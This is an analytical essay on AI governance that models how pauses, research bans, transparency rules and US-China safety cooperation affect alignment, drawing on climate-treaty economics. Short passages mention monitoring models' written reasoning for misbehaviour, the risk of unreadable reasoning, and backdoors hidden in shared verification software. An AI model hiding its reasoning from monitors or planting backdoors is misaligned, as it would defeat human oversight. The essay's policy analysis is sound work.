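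Plan A instead lets computing power grow while governments hold back algorithmic improvements. A commenter pointed out that an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect in a world with so many chips. Another preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance slowly, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

The value of a delay also depends on whether the agreement lasts. Suppose an agreement has the same chance of collapsing at every moment and lasts *L* years on average. The chance that researchers succeed before it collapses is *aL*/(1 + *aL*). At a research rate of *a* = 0.1, an agreement that lasts four years on average gives them a 29% chance, compared with 33% for a guaranteed four years. The switch from complements to substitutes still comes at *aL* = 1, where the chance of success is now 50%. Scher and colleagues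 want the halt to last as long as necessary, possibly decades. But they accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried a small delay of its own, postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main reasons for the delay, which were to allow time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He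 called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic continued the rest of its research and development.

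Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This may matter more than the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment researchers have two years to succeed, at a rate of 0.2 per year. Three extra days would add about 0.1 percentage points to their chance of success. If the reassigned staff raised the rate to 0.21, they would add 1.3 points. Anthropic needed no agreement to move its staff, though competition limits how many people a company can spare from its main business.

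Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. In the AI Futures Project's model, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Even the longer waiting period would cause a much shorter delay than the year or two Amodei hopes for or the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

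Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the standard Anthropic is trying to meet. Amodei hopes rivals will copy the company's good practices, but Mowshowitz considers even those "woefully inadequate". He therefore thinks that spreading them does not justify a strategy that also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence.

### When safety research is also capability research

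A limit on computing power alone would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Under MIRI's draft, states must ban training above 10²⁴ operations, but nobody needs permission to train below 10²².

Progress can also come in leaps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

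An agreement that paused capability research could hurt alignment. Belrose argued that the two kinds of research are almost inseparable, so alignment could not flourish while capability research was on hold. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A ban on better training methods in the years before ChatGPT might have covered it.

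The time model shows roughly how much alignment research an agreement could stop without reducing the total. If a ban stops a share *s* of the research, the remaining rate is *a*(1 − *s*). An agreement that extends the time available from *T*₀ years to *T*₁ increases the total amount of research only if *s* is below 1 − *T*₀/*T*₁.

| Time without an agreement | Time with one | Share of alignment research it could stop and still break even |
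|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 years | 33% |
| 2 years | 6 years | 67% |
| 2 years | 20 years | 90% |

A long halt can therefore justify a broad research ban that would defeat the purpose of a short one. Scher and colleagues plan for a halt of decades, which could be a net benefit even if it ended most current alignment work, provided it lasted that long. Someone who expects only a year or two of extra time could justify losing much less of that work.

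### The research ban in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. It names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed;
- methods for training across many scattered sites, or for getting around the computation limits;
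- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The article on research exempts work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not advance general abilities. It does not list alignment among its exemptions. The article on training lets officials make exceptions for activities they consider safe, and gives safety evaluations as an example.

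A new international technical body would set the boundaries of restricted research. Its research division, with a representative from every member state, would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. Members could not fund, publish, teach or host banned research. The body's head could make urgent changes to the boundaries immediately, but these would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved them. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

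The effect on alignment research would vary by method. The training limits would not affect researchers who study an existing model's internals or test how it responds to prompts, because they do not train anything. A researcher with a new way to train models to be honest would face more obstacles. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement could use at most 10²³ operations. Above 10²², the researcher would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list, which would not yet include the new method. An exception might help, but it is unclear from the draft whether one would also waive the list requirement.

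Researchers could still run smaller experiments without approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and adjusting a finished model usually takes far less computation than building one. The more serious problem is that some alignment methods may work on small models but fail on large ones, and researchers would need approval to test them on large models.

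That approval matters because ending the agreement could depend on progress in alignment research. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once the field has spent years successfully solving problems and experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Researchers would have to do this work under rules that make some of their experiments harder. States could explicitly exempt alignment research, but a developer could then describe capability research as alignment, so officials would still have to judge individual projects. A fast approval route for alignment experiments might therefore help more than a broad exemption.

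### Opening the research to everyone

Plan A would deal with dangerous research by making nearly all of it public. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, listed total research transparency as its second principle, after buying time. Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would develop new models only in special data centres monitored by the United States and China. Almost all the algorithms, code and experimental records would become public, while model weights and some training data would stay inside. To make the weights hard to steal, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second.

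Anyone could buy computing time in these centres and run experiments on the newest models, including models still in training. The AI Futures Project points out that only a small fraction of the people qualified to do alignment research can study the latest models in 2026, because the rest work outside the leading companies. Opening access would therefore speed up alignment research even if no new researchers were trained.

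In the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member described the difficulty of assessing AI companies without full transparency. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI models, METR's staff had to decide in advance what to ask the companies and justify each question, which left no room to find problems they had not thought of. For months, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the companies' answers. When a wider range of experts joined, they raised many new considerations. With full transparency, outsiders could have discussed the evidence together from the first day.

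Openness might also slow capability research by making it less profitable, since a company gains less from a better algorithm if its rivals can copy it immediately. The AI Futures Project gives the example of models that "think" in written words, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. A company might be tempted to replace this with a more efficient form of reasoning that nobody can read. Under full transparency, it would lose the ability to check the model's reasoning in exchange for an advantage that its competitors would soon share. Some incentive would remain, however, because being first by even a few weeks might still be worth money.

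The price of openness is that secret projects could use the published algorithms. The AI Futures Project compared several levels of secrecy and estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Approach | Who sees the research | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure boundary, with edited reports for others | 47% |
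| Algorithmic security | People who may not leave the site or send information out | 14% |

The AI Futures Project calls these figures very rough and says that its staff are not security experts. If the figures are about right, ordinary secrecy protects less than expected, because researchers remember ideas after they leave work. Publishing everything would raise leakage from 47% to 67%, while preventing most leaks would require researchers to live in isolation. A government that cannot impose such isolation would lose fairly little secrecy by choosing full transparency.

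The commenter who favoured work by theorists feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. They wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge, and noted that Google had freely published the transformer. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make such a discovery less likely. Kokotajlo argued that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe.

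Secrecy would not remove the danger if both governments still knew the algorithm. A participant in the same discussion asked what would stop each government from secretly running its own superintelligence. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad news and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%, but thought any delay before the discovery was worthwhile.

Four imaginary projects show how differently the two sets of rules would treat alignment researchers.

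| Project | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Study the inside of an existing model | No training involved, so the training limits do not apply | Open to anyone who buys computing time |
| Test a new honesty-training method on a large model | Free up to 10²² operations, then needs approval | Open to anyone, within agreed limits |
| Develop a design that is easier to understand but needs much less training | Probably restricted, because it saves computation | Governments decide, with public evidence |
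| Measure how often a new model misbehaves | Officials can grant an exception | Allowed, but the results become public |

The third project is the hardest for both MIRI's draft and Plan A. A model that was easier to understand would help alignment, but the saving in computation would also help anyone building AI in secret. MIRI's draft would probably give up the alignment benefit to avoid that danger. Under Plan A, governments could consult a wide range of experts before deciding, but the idea might already be public by then. The fourth project exposes a weakness in Plan A that the AI Futures Project admits. Companies may avoid research that could embarrass them if they cannot keep the results private, and studies of misbehaviour are among the most useful kinds of safety research. Regulators could counter this by requiring the studies.

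In the time model, MIRI's ban would lengthen *T* but reduce *a* to some extent, while Plan A's openness would raise *a* and might shorten *T*. If access for outsiders doubled the rate of alignment research, Plan A's openness rule would be worth having unless leaks cut the available time by more than half. Nobody has measured how much access would speed up the research or how much time leaks would take away.

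Plan A's rule would also be difficult to adopt. The METR staff member, who supports it, acknowledges that it would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and expects that states will probably have to settle for something more limited. The rule would also be harder to reverse than MIRI's ban, which states could relax if it held alignment back too much. As a commenter objected in *AI 2040 Plan A*, nobody can make published research secret again. Governments that are unsure could first give outside alignment researchers access to the models and decide later whether to publish the algorithms.

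## Can rival states do safety research together?

Governments that reject Plan A's full openness could still share alignment research and keep the rest secret. An AI disaster in one country could harm all the others, so a state is safer if its rivals also know how to control their systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if one state finds ways to handle the alignment problem and shares them, others are likely to adopt them. Sharing would also signal that the state wants to avoid a race.

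Suppose two states each do alignment research for four years before both build dangerous systems, with a success rate of 0.1 per year. Each has a 33% chance of succeeding. If they keep their results secret, both must succeed to avoid disaster, so the chance of avoiding it is 11%. If they share, one success protects both, and the chance rises to 55%. The 11% and 55% figures hold only if the two states' chances are independent. If both follow the same line of research and always succeed or fail together, the chance is 33% with or without sharing. Rivals therefore gain more from sharing if they also agree to try different approaches.

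Sharing also changes how much extra research in one country is worth:

| Yearly success rate in each state | Gain from doubling one state's rate, results secret | Gain from doubling one state's rate, results shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 points | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 2 points |

Sharing discoveries complements research when success is unlikely, because a discovery in one country then protects both. It becomes a substitute when success is likely, because the states would probably have solved the problem without sharing.

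Joint work also has practical benefits. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that common testing methods would let countries build on each other's results. States could also jointly fund a computing cluster large enough for experiments that academics cannot afford. Rivals have pooled money for the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, but ITER is nine years behind schedule and private companies are on track to overtake it.

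### The risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that a state takes when it does safety research with a rival:

- The research could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the state itself.
- It could reveal secrets about other strategic technology. For example, researchers who estimate the damage an AI cyberattack could do may need to know how a country's networks are built.
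- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then consider how far each risk applies to four areas of research.

| Area | Why the risk may be low | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | They mostly confirm claims about a system and do not improve it | Inspectors may see secrets, and a rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
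| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all sides already know | States may shape standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared system makes a rival's progress easier to notice | Software and chips for safety work can also serve capability research, and a rival could tamper with them |
| Evaluations | They measure a system and do not improve it directly | Testing methods can raise a model's performance or reveal security secrets |

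Verification and protocols appear to be the easier areas for cooperation. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for instance, is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. Developers of verification tools could reduce the risk of hidden backdoors by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols could define an AI incident, set the risk level at which a company should stop, or specify how to secure model weights. Two governments could agree on a standard for protecting weights without showing each other their own defences.

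Evaluations are less suited to cooperation because testers try to draw out a model's best performance. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives a rival a way to measure its progress towards it. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in joint tests for false or biased answers, or in research on whether tests are reliable. They do not think states should avoid the two harder areas altogether.

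They did not rate the core of alignment research, such as interpretability or training models to behave well. But they give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance, so joint work on training methods would probably face the first two risks. The risk of joint interpretability work depends on the model. Researchers from rival states could study a small public model together at little risk, but they would need a company's weights to study its best model.

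These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rank the risks differently. Bucknall and colleagues also leave the specific benefits of each area to future work. This omission matters because protocols record existing knowledge, which is largely why they are low-risk and also why they add little to alignment. A new training method could do much more for alignment, but a leading state has more reason to keep it secret.

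### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leading state might share more if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a deal in which the lagging state gives up the most dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states are not secretly building weapons. The agency cannot punish violators itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or use force (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

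In Stafford and Trager's model, two states do research that may lead to transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both. The states can make a deal under which only the leader does research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting without one, which usually means a race.

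If the laggard stops its research in exchange for the leader's technology, the leader is certain to get transformative AI first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Accidents also become rarer. If each state's research causes 0.05 accidents per period on average, having one state do research instead of two cuts the total from 0.10 to 0.05.

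The size of the gap determines whether both sides accept. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. The winner of the race gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's head start | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Race | Share | Race |
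| 2 discoveries | Accept the deal | Share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Accept the deal | Keep its discoveries | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader three discoveries ahead has little fear of losing, so it would rather not give up 0.45 per period for each discovery it shares. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader never has enough reason to share. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

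The leader could offer money instead, but the gap would then grow. Once the laggard was too far behind to be a threat, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expected this might refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise.

Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can work without full monitoring. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. They do not report a version that combines both limits.

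One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only restricted the spread of nuclear weapons, and many states without them objected. The final version also promised those states help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

The treaty's record does not clearly prove that the bargain worked. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also discouraged states from building nuclear weapons, and that some studies found states were more likely to seek them after receiving civilian nuclear help. One historian they cite doubts that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. But after India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some states to join.

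With AI, it is hard to find knowledge that is both worth trading and safe to share. The nuclear powers offered technology for producing electricity. Alignment methods might be too small a reward unless they also made AI more useful, a side effect that Bucknall and colleagues count as a risk.

### When help for a laggard backfires

Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard can use shared discoveries without causing accidents. *Safety Not Guaranteed* drops that assumption. In that model, helping a laggard catch up lowers the risk of disaster if the laggard had been cutting corners to compete, but raises it if the laggard had been waiting, because a second state then enters the contest.

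The model does not separate safety knowledge from other technical knowledge, so this result applies best to safety methods that also make AI more capable. A method that only made AI safer would not help a laggard catch up, but it could still lead to risk compensation, especially when enmity is low. A partial fix might persuade a cautious laggard to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, while a complete fix would make that system safe. A leader that wants to help a cautious rival may therefore do better to share a method only once it works reliably.

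### What the United States told the Soviet Union

Supporters of sharing safety research often mention permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a secret code from using a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

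The precedent is therefore narrower than "sharing nuclear safety technology" suggests. The Americans explained how a basic lock worked but withheld details that might have exposed weapon secrets. A lock also does not make a weapon more powerful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use these locks as an example of a trade-off between military capability and safety, since a commander without the code cannot fire.

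Nuclear weapon locks are a close comparison for an alignment method that researchers could explain in a few pages and that does not improve a model's performance. They are a weaker comparison for a method that works only with detailed knowledge of a company's training process, because sharing the method would mean sharing that knowledge, whereas a lock can be explained without describing the warhead. Later nuclear exchanges went further than a basic explanation. From 1994, American nuclear laboratories worked directly with Russian and Chinese ones on preventing accidents and theft, but the work with China ended in 1999 and the work with Russia in 2005.

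### What exists now

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest joint scientific project on AI risk. The British government led work on an interim version, published in May 2024 with the participation of the European Union, the United Nations and 30 countries, including the United States and China. A full edition followed in 2025. Because the report reviews existing research, countries can contribute without running experiments together or showing each other their models. Bucknall and colleagues think such reviews can help rivals reach a consensus, though political pressure could distort them.

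The International Network of AI Safety Institutes does more hands-on work. Its members ran a pilot testing exercise with software from the British institute and a Singaporean foundation, and the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. But China was not among the network's founding members, so these exercises are better evidence of how friendly states cooperate than of how rivals do.

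Official contact between the United States and China has been much more limited. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the talks a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

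The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety problems. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reported that US export controls on advanced chips were not on the agenda.

Both governments then made two written commitments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The first is to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The second is to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither requires joint research, common tests or limits on development.

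The leaders' public positions were further apart. At the September summit, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

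The November understanding on military AI rests on a spoken account that Bessent gave CNBC after returning from Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported. Udinmwen noted that neither side has explained how it will work. The September commitments give the two governments more to hold each other to, because both published them in writing.

### Has scientific contact led to political agreement?

American and Chinese scientists were working together long before their governments discussed AI. Researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, Bucknall and colleagues report, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers on AI safety still have no foreign co-author. The two countries' presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. In November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control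 over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a political principle that did not depend on a new research result.

This history offers little evidence that joint research leads to agreements by itself, or that governments have accepted scientific contact as a replacement for agreements. Trump's opposition to global regulation is a simpler explanation for the lack of binding limits.

Weak institutions may be another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that governments need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, and that without such agencies, support from national leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

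Scientists could help governments decide what to report through the new incident channel. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before anyone reports it, and what information to share with whom. Officials and researchers could work on this without exchanging models or secret methods. Until countries agree, a government whose AI system breaks into a foreign network could decide that the event is too minor to report.

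## Which kinds of technology help an agreement hold?

An agreement between rival states lasts only while each gains by keeping it, regardless of what they learn together. Environmental economists have long studied how technology affects this incentive, because no world government can force a country to cut its emissions. They find that some technologies strengthen an agreement and others weaken it, even when both kinds are useful in themselves.

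### The gain from cheating and the loss that follows

Economists usually study self-enforcing agreements as repeated games, in which countries face the same choice in every period and can react to what the others did before. In the simplest version, every country cooperates until one cheats, and from the next period on none of them cooperates.

Suppose a country gains *D* in the period when it cheats, and then loses *L* in every later period because cooperation has ended. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the country's patience. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next period is worth 90% as much as the same payoff now. The future losses add up to *L*δ/(1 − δ) in today's terms. The country keeps the agreement if *D* is no larger than that, which means δ must be at least *D*/(*D* + *L*).

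For example, two countries might each choose to emit one unit of pollution or none. Emitting is worth 6 to the country that does it, but each unit does 4 worth of harm to both countries. If neither emits, each gets 0. A country that cheats alone gets 6 − 4 = 2, so *D* is 2. If both emit, each gets 6 − 8 = −2, so *L* is also 2. The agreement holds if δ is at least 0.5.

A period here is the time one country needs to notice cheating and respond. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the two countries could keep this agreement if a period lasted six years, but not seven.

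### Green technology, brown technology and adaptation

Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, add technology to this game. In each period, countries first invest and then choose how much to pollute. They can invest in three kinds of technology:

- Green technology, such as wind power, replaces fossil fuels and makes extra pollution less valuable to the country.
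- Brown technology, such as drilling equipment, makes extra pollution more valuable.
- Adaptation, such as sturdier infrastructure, reduces the harm that pollution does to the country.

Patient countries can invest the ideal amount in green technology, brown technology and adaptation and still keep their promises. Harstad and colleagues show that when countries are less patient, the best agreement they can sustain has them invest more than the ideal amount in green technology and less than the ideal amount in the other two. The researchers describe the result on adaptation as their most controversial.

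The two-country example shows why. Suppose green technology lowers the value of emitting from 6 to 5, brown technology raises it to 7, and adaptation lowers the harm per unit from 4 to 3.5. The table excludes the technologies' costs.

| Technology | Gain from cheating | Lowest δ if the technology wears out each period | Lowest δ if it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Green | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
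| Brown | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Adaptation | 2.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

In the basic model, technology wears out after one period. Adaptation then weakens the agreement only because a well-protected country suffers less from its own extra pollution, which makes cheating more tempting. If the protection lasts, it also reduces the harm from the breakdown that follows cheating, so countries must be even more patient for the agreement to hold. Lasting green technology has the opposite effect, because a country that cheats cannot quickly get rid of its wind farms, and while it has them it values pollution less.

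Investing more than the ideal amount wastes money, but it can save the agreement. Suppose δ is only 0.4, so the agreement fails without extra investment. Each country then spends more on short-lived green technology, which wastes 0.2 per period but cuts the gain from cheating from 2 to 1.2. The loss from ending cooperation also falls, from 2 per period to 1.8, because the waste would end too. The agreement now holds if δ is at least 1.2/(1.2 + 1.8), which is exactly 0.4. Each country gets −0.2 per period instead of the −2 it would get if both polluted.

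Harstad and colleagues conclude that the countries most tempted to cheat should invest the most in green technology, or the least in the other two kinds, because their promises are not credible otherwise. In practice, negotiators often let reluctant countries do less in order to keep them in the agreement.

Better monitoring also helps. If δ is 0.6, the future losses in the two-country example are worth 3 today, which outweighs the gain of 2 from cheating. But if the other country has only a 50% chance of noticing, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and a country gains by cheating. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least 67% with no special technology, 33% with short-lived green technology and 83% with short-lived adaptation. Green technology can make up for weak inspections, while adaptation requires stronger ones. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) finds that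 countries able to monitor each other better can also agree on deeper cuts.

The rule about green technology has an exception. Harstad shows that when investment is cheap and solves most of the problem, countries may be more tempted to underinvest than to pollute. The best agreement can then require less green investment than countries would choose for themselves. A country with plenty of clean energy gains little from polluting, so others won't believe its threat to start polluting again if they cheat.

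The historical evidence fits the theory but does not test it well. Harstad and colleagues point to Canada, which invested heavily in extracting oil from tar sands and in 2011 withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The European Union largely complied with the protocol. In a later package, it required its members to plan their renewable energy by 2010, three years before annual emission limits began. But the EU can also enforce rules on its members, so technology may explain only part of the difference. Harstad acknowledges that there have been only two global climate agreements to learn from.

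### Does adaptation keep countries from joining?

An agreement can also fail because too few countries sign it. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) sets out a common model of climate treaties in which only three countries sign, no matter how many countries exist. A fourth country would do better to stay out and benefit from the other three's cuts than to join and pay for deeper cuts of its own.

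Economists disagree about whether adaptation leads more countries to join a climate agreement. *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game* (Borrero and Rubio, 2021) reviews several models in which it does. In the paper's own model, adaptation makes almost no difference unless it removes nearly all the harm. For 100 countries to sign a treaty covering both emissions and adaptation, adaptation would have to cut the damage from each extra unit of pollution by 99.96%. Below that level, only three sign. A treaty on adaptation alone attracts at most six countries.

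Rubio (2018), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, compares two ways adaptation might reduce damage. In one, more countries cooperate as the gains from full cooperation grow, while in the other the treaty never has more than three members. Finus, Furini and Rohrer find in a more general model that stable groups are usually either small, or large with little to gain from cooperating.

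This is consistent with the result about compliance, because a country that refuses to join faces a different choice from one that joins and cheats. The other countries take a refusal into account from the start, but they keep making their promised cuts until they discover cheating. In their basic model, Harstad and colleagues therefore find that compliance is harder to secure than participation. Adaptation might bring more countries into a treaty while also making them more likely to break it.

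### Breakthrough technologies

In 2006, Barrett studied treaties for developing and adopting breakthrough technologies. He concluded that they generally do no better than treaties for cutting emissions, according to *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009). The exception was technology with increasing returns, which becomes cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it, so each country that switches makes switching more attractive to the rest.

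Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, explains how research could create that situation. Suppose ten countries use a polluting technology. A country that switches to a clean one avoids harm worth 5 to itself, and gives every other country the same benefit. Each switch also lowers the cost for the remaining countries by 0.4. Research can reduce the initial cost:

| Cost of switching first | Cost after the other nine have switched | When switching pays for one country |
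|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | Never |
| 8 | 4.4 | After eight others have switched |
| 6 | 2.4 | After three others have switched |
| 4 | 0.4 | Always |

In the first row, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would have to punish those that did not switch. In the second and third rows, they only have to coordinate. A treaty that took effect once enough countries had joined would enforce itself, because the rest would then want to switch too. In the last row, they need no treaty. Research therefore first makes a treaty possible, then makes it easier to reach as costs fall further, and finally makes it unnecessary.

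Coordination can still fail, because the first country to switch in the second row loses 3 if nobody follows. Narita and Wagner argue in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* that the increasing returns that make full cooperation self-enforcing also make countries less sure what others will do, which makes full cooperation harder to reach.

Someone must also pay for the research. Barrett notes that it may be worth funding for all countries together but not for any one of them. Hoel and de Zeeuw are more hopeful than Barrett was in 2006, because their model assumes that extra research keeps lowering the cost of adoption. Suppose ten countries each gain 1 whenever any of them adopts a technology. Research costing 60 in total would bring the cost of adoption down to 1. If each country pays 6 for research and 1 to adopt, it gains 10, for a net gain of 3. No country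 wants to pay less, because the research would then fall short and nobody would adopt. The countries could do this without a treaty, but they could also end up with none of them paying. A large group that cooperates can sometimes do better by choosing a more efficient amount of research.

An expensive technology can also help an agreement hold. Barrett models machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In one simulation with 100 countries, removing a unit costs 19.5 and is worth 1 to each country, so removal is worthwhile only if at least 20 countries act together. If one of the 20 left, the others would stop using the machines, which gives each country a reason to stay. A treaty covering both the machines and ordinary emission cuts has 20 members instead of three and raises the countries' total benefit from 10,538 to 63,960, compared with 580,500 under full cooperation.

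### Why invest early if others will ask for more?

Climate treaties have usually limited emissions and left investment to each country. This creates a hold-up problem. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so others ask it to cut more in the next round of talks. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

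Suppose two countries negotiate total emissions and divide them so that each has the same amount of energy. Before the talks, one country builds wind farms that produce 10 units. If total emissions stay the same, the negotiators will lower its emission allowance by 5 and raise the other country's by 5. The first country therefore pays for all 10 units but gains only 5.

A country that expects this will invest less. Harstad shows that a series of short agreements can therefore leave every country worse off than no agreement, if the lost investment matters more than the emission cuts. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) finds that investment is also too low when an agreement is close to expiring. An article from the University of Oslo describes his remedy, a long and ambitious agreement that countries renegotiate before it ends. If the talks fail, the old limits stay in force. A country that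 has invested can accept those limits, so it bargains from a stronger position.

The hold-up problem can help by drawing more countries into a treaty. In another of Harstad's models, when a country stays out, the members sign only a short agreement, hoping that it will join the next one. Nobody invests much under a short agreement, which also hurts the country that stayed out and so makes staying out less attractive.

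### Sorting technical work on AI

These economists write about pollution, so applying their categories to AI is an inference, not their finding. In the analogy, racing corresponds to polluting. Technical work resembles green technology if it makes restraint less of a sacrifice or cheating less rewarding. It resembles adaptation if it makes an unrestrained race less harmful, and brown technology if it makes racing more profitable.

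How a lower safety tax affects compliance depends on what the agreement restricts. Suppose the agreement sets a safety standard, and meeting it lowers a system's performance by 20%. A developer that cheats avoids that loss. If researchers cut the tax to 5%, the developer gains only a quarter as much by cheating, so the research works like green technology. If the agreement instead caps capability, the same research works more like brown technology, because it makes a system above the cap more useful.

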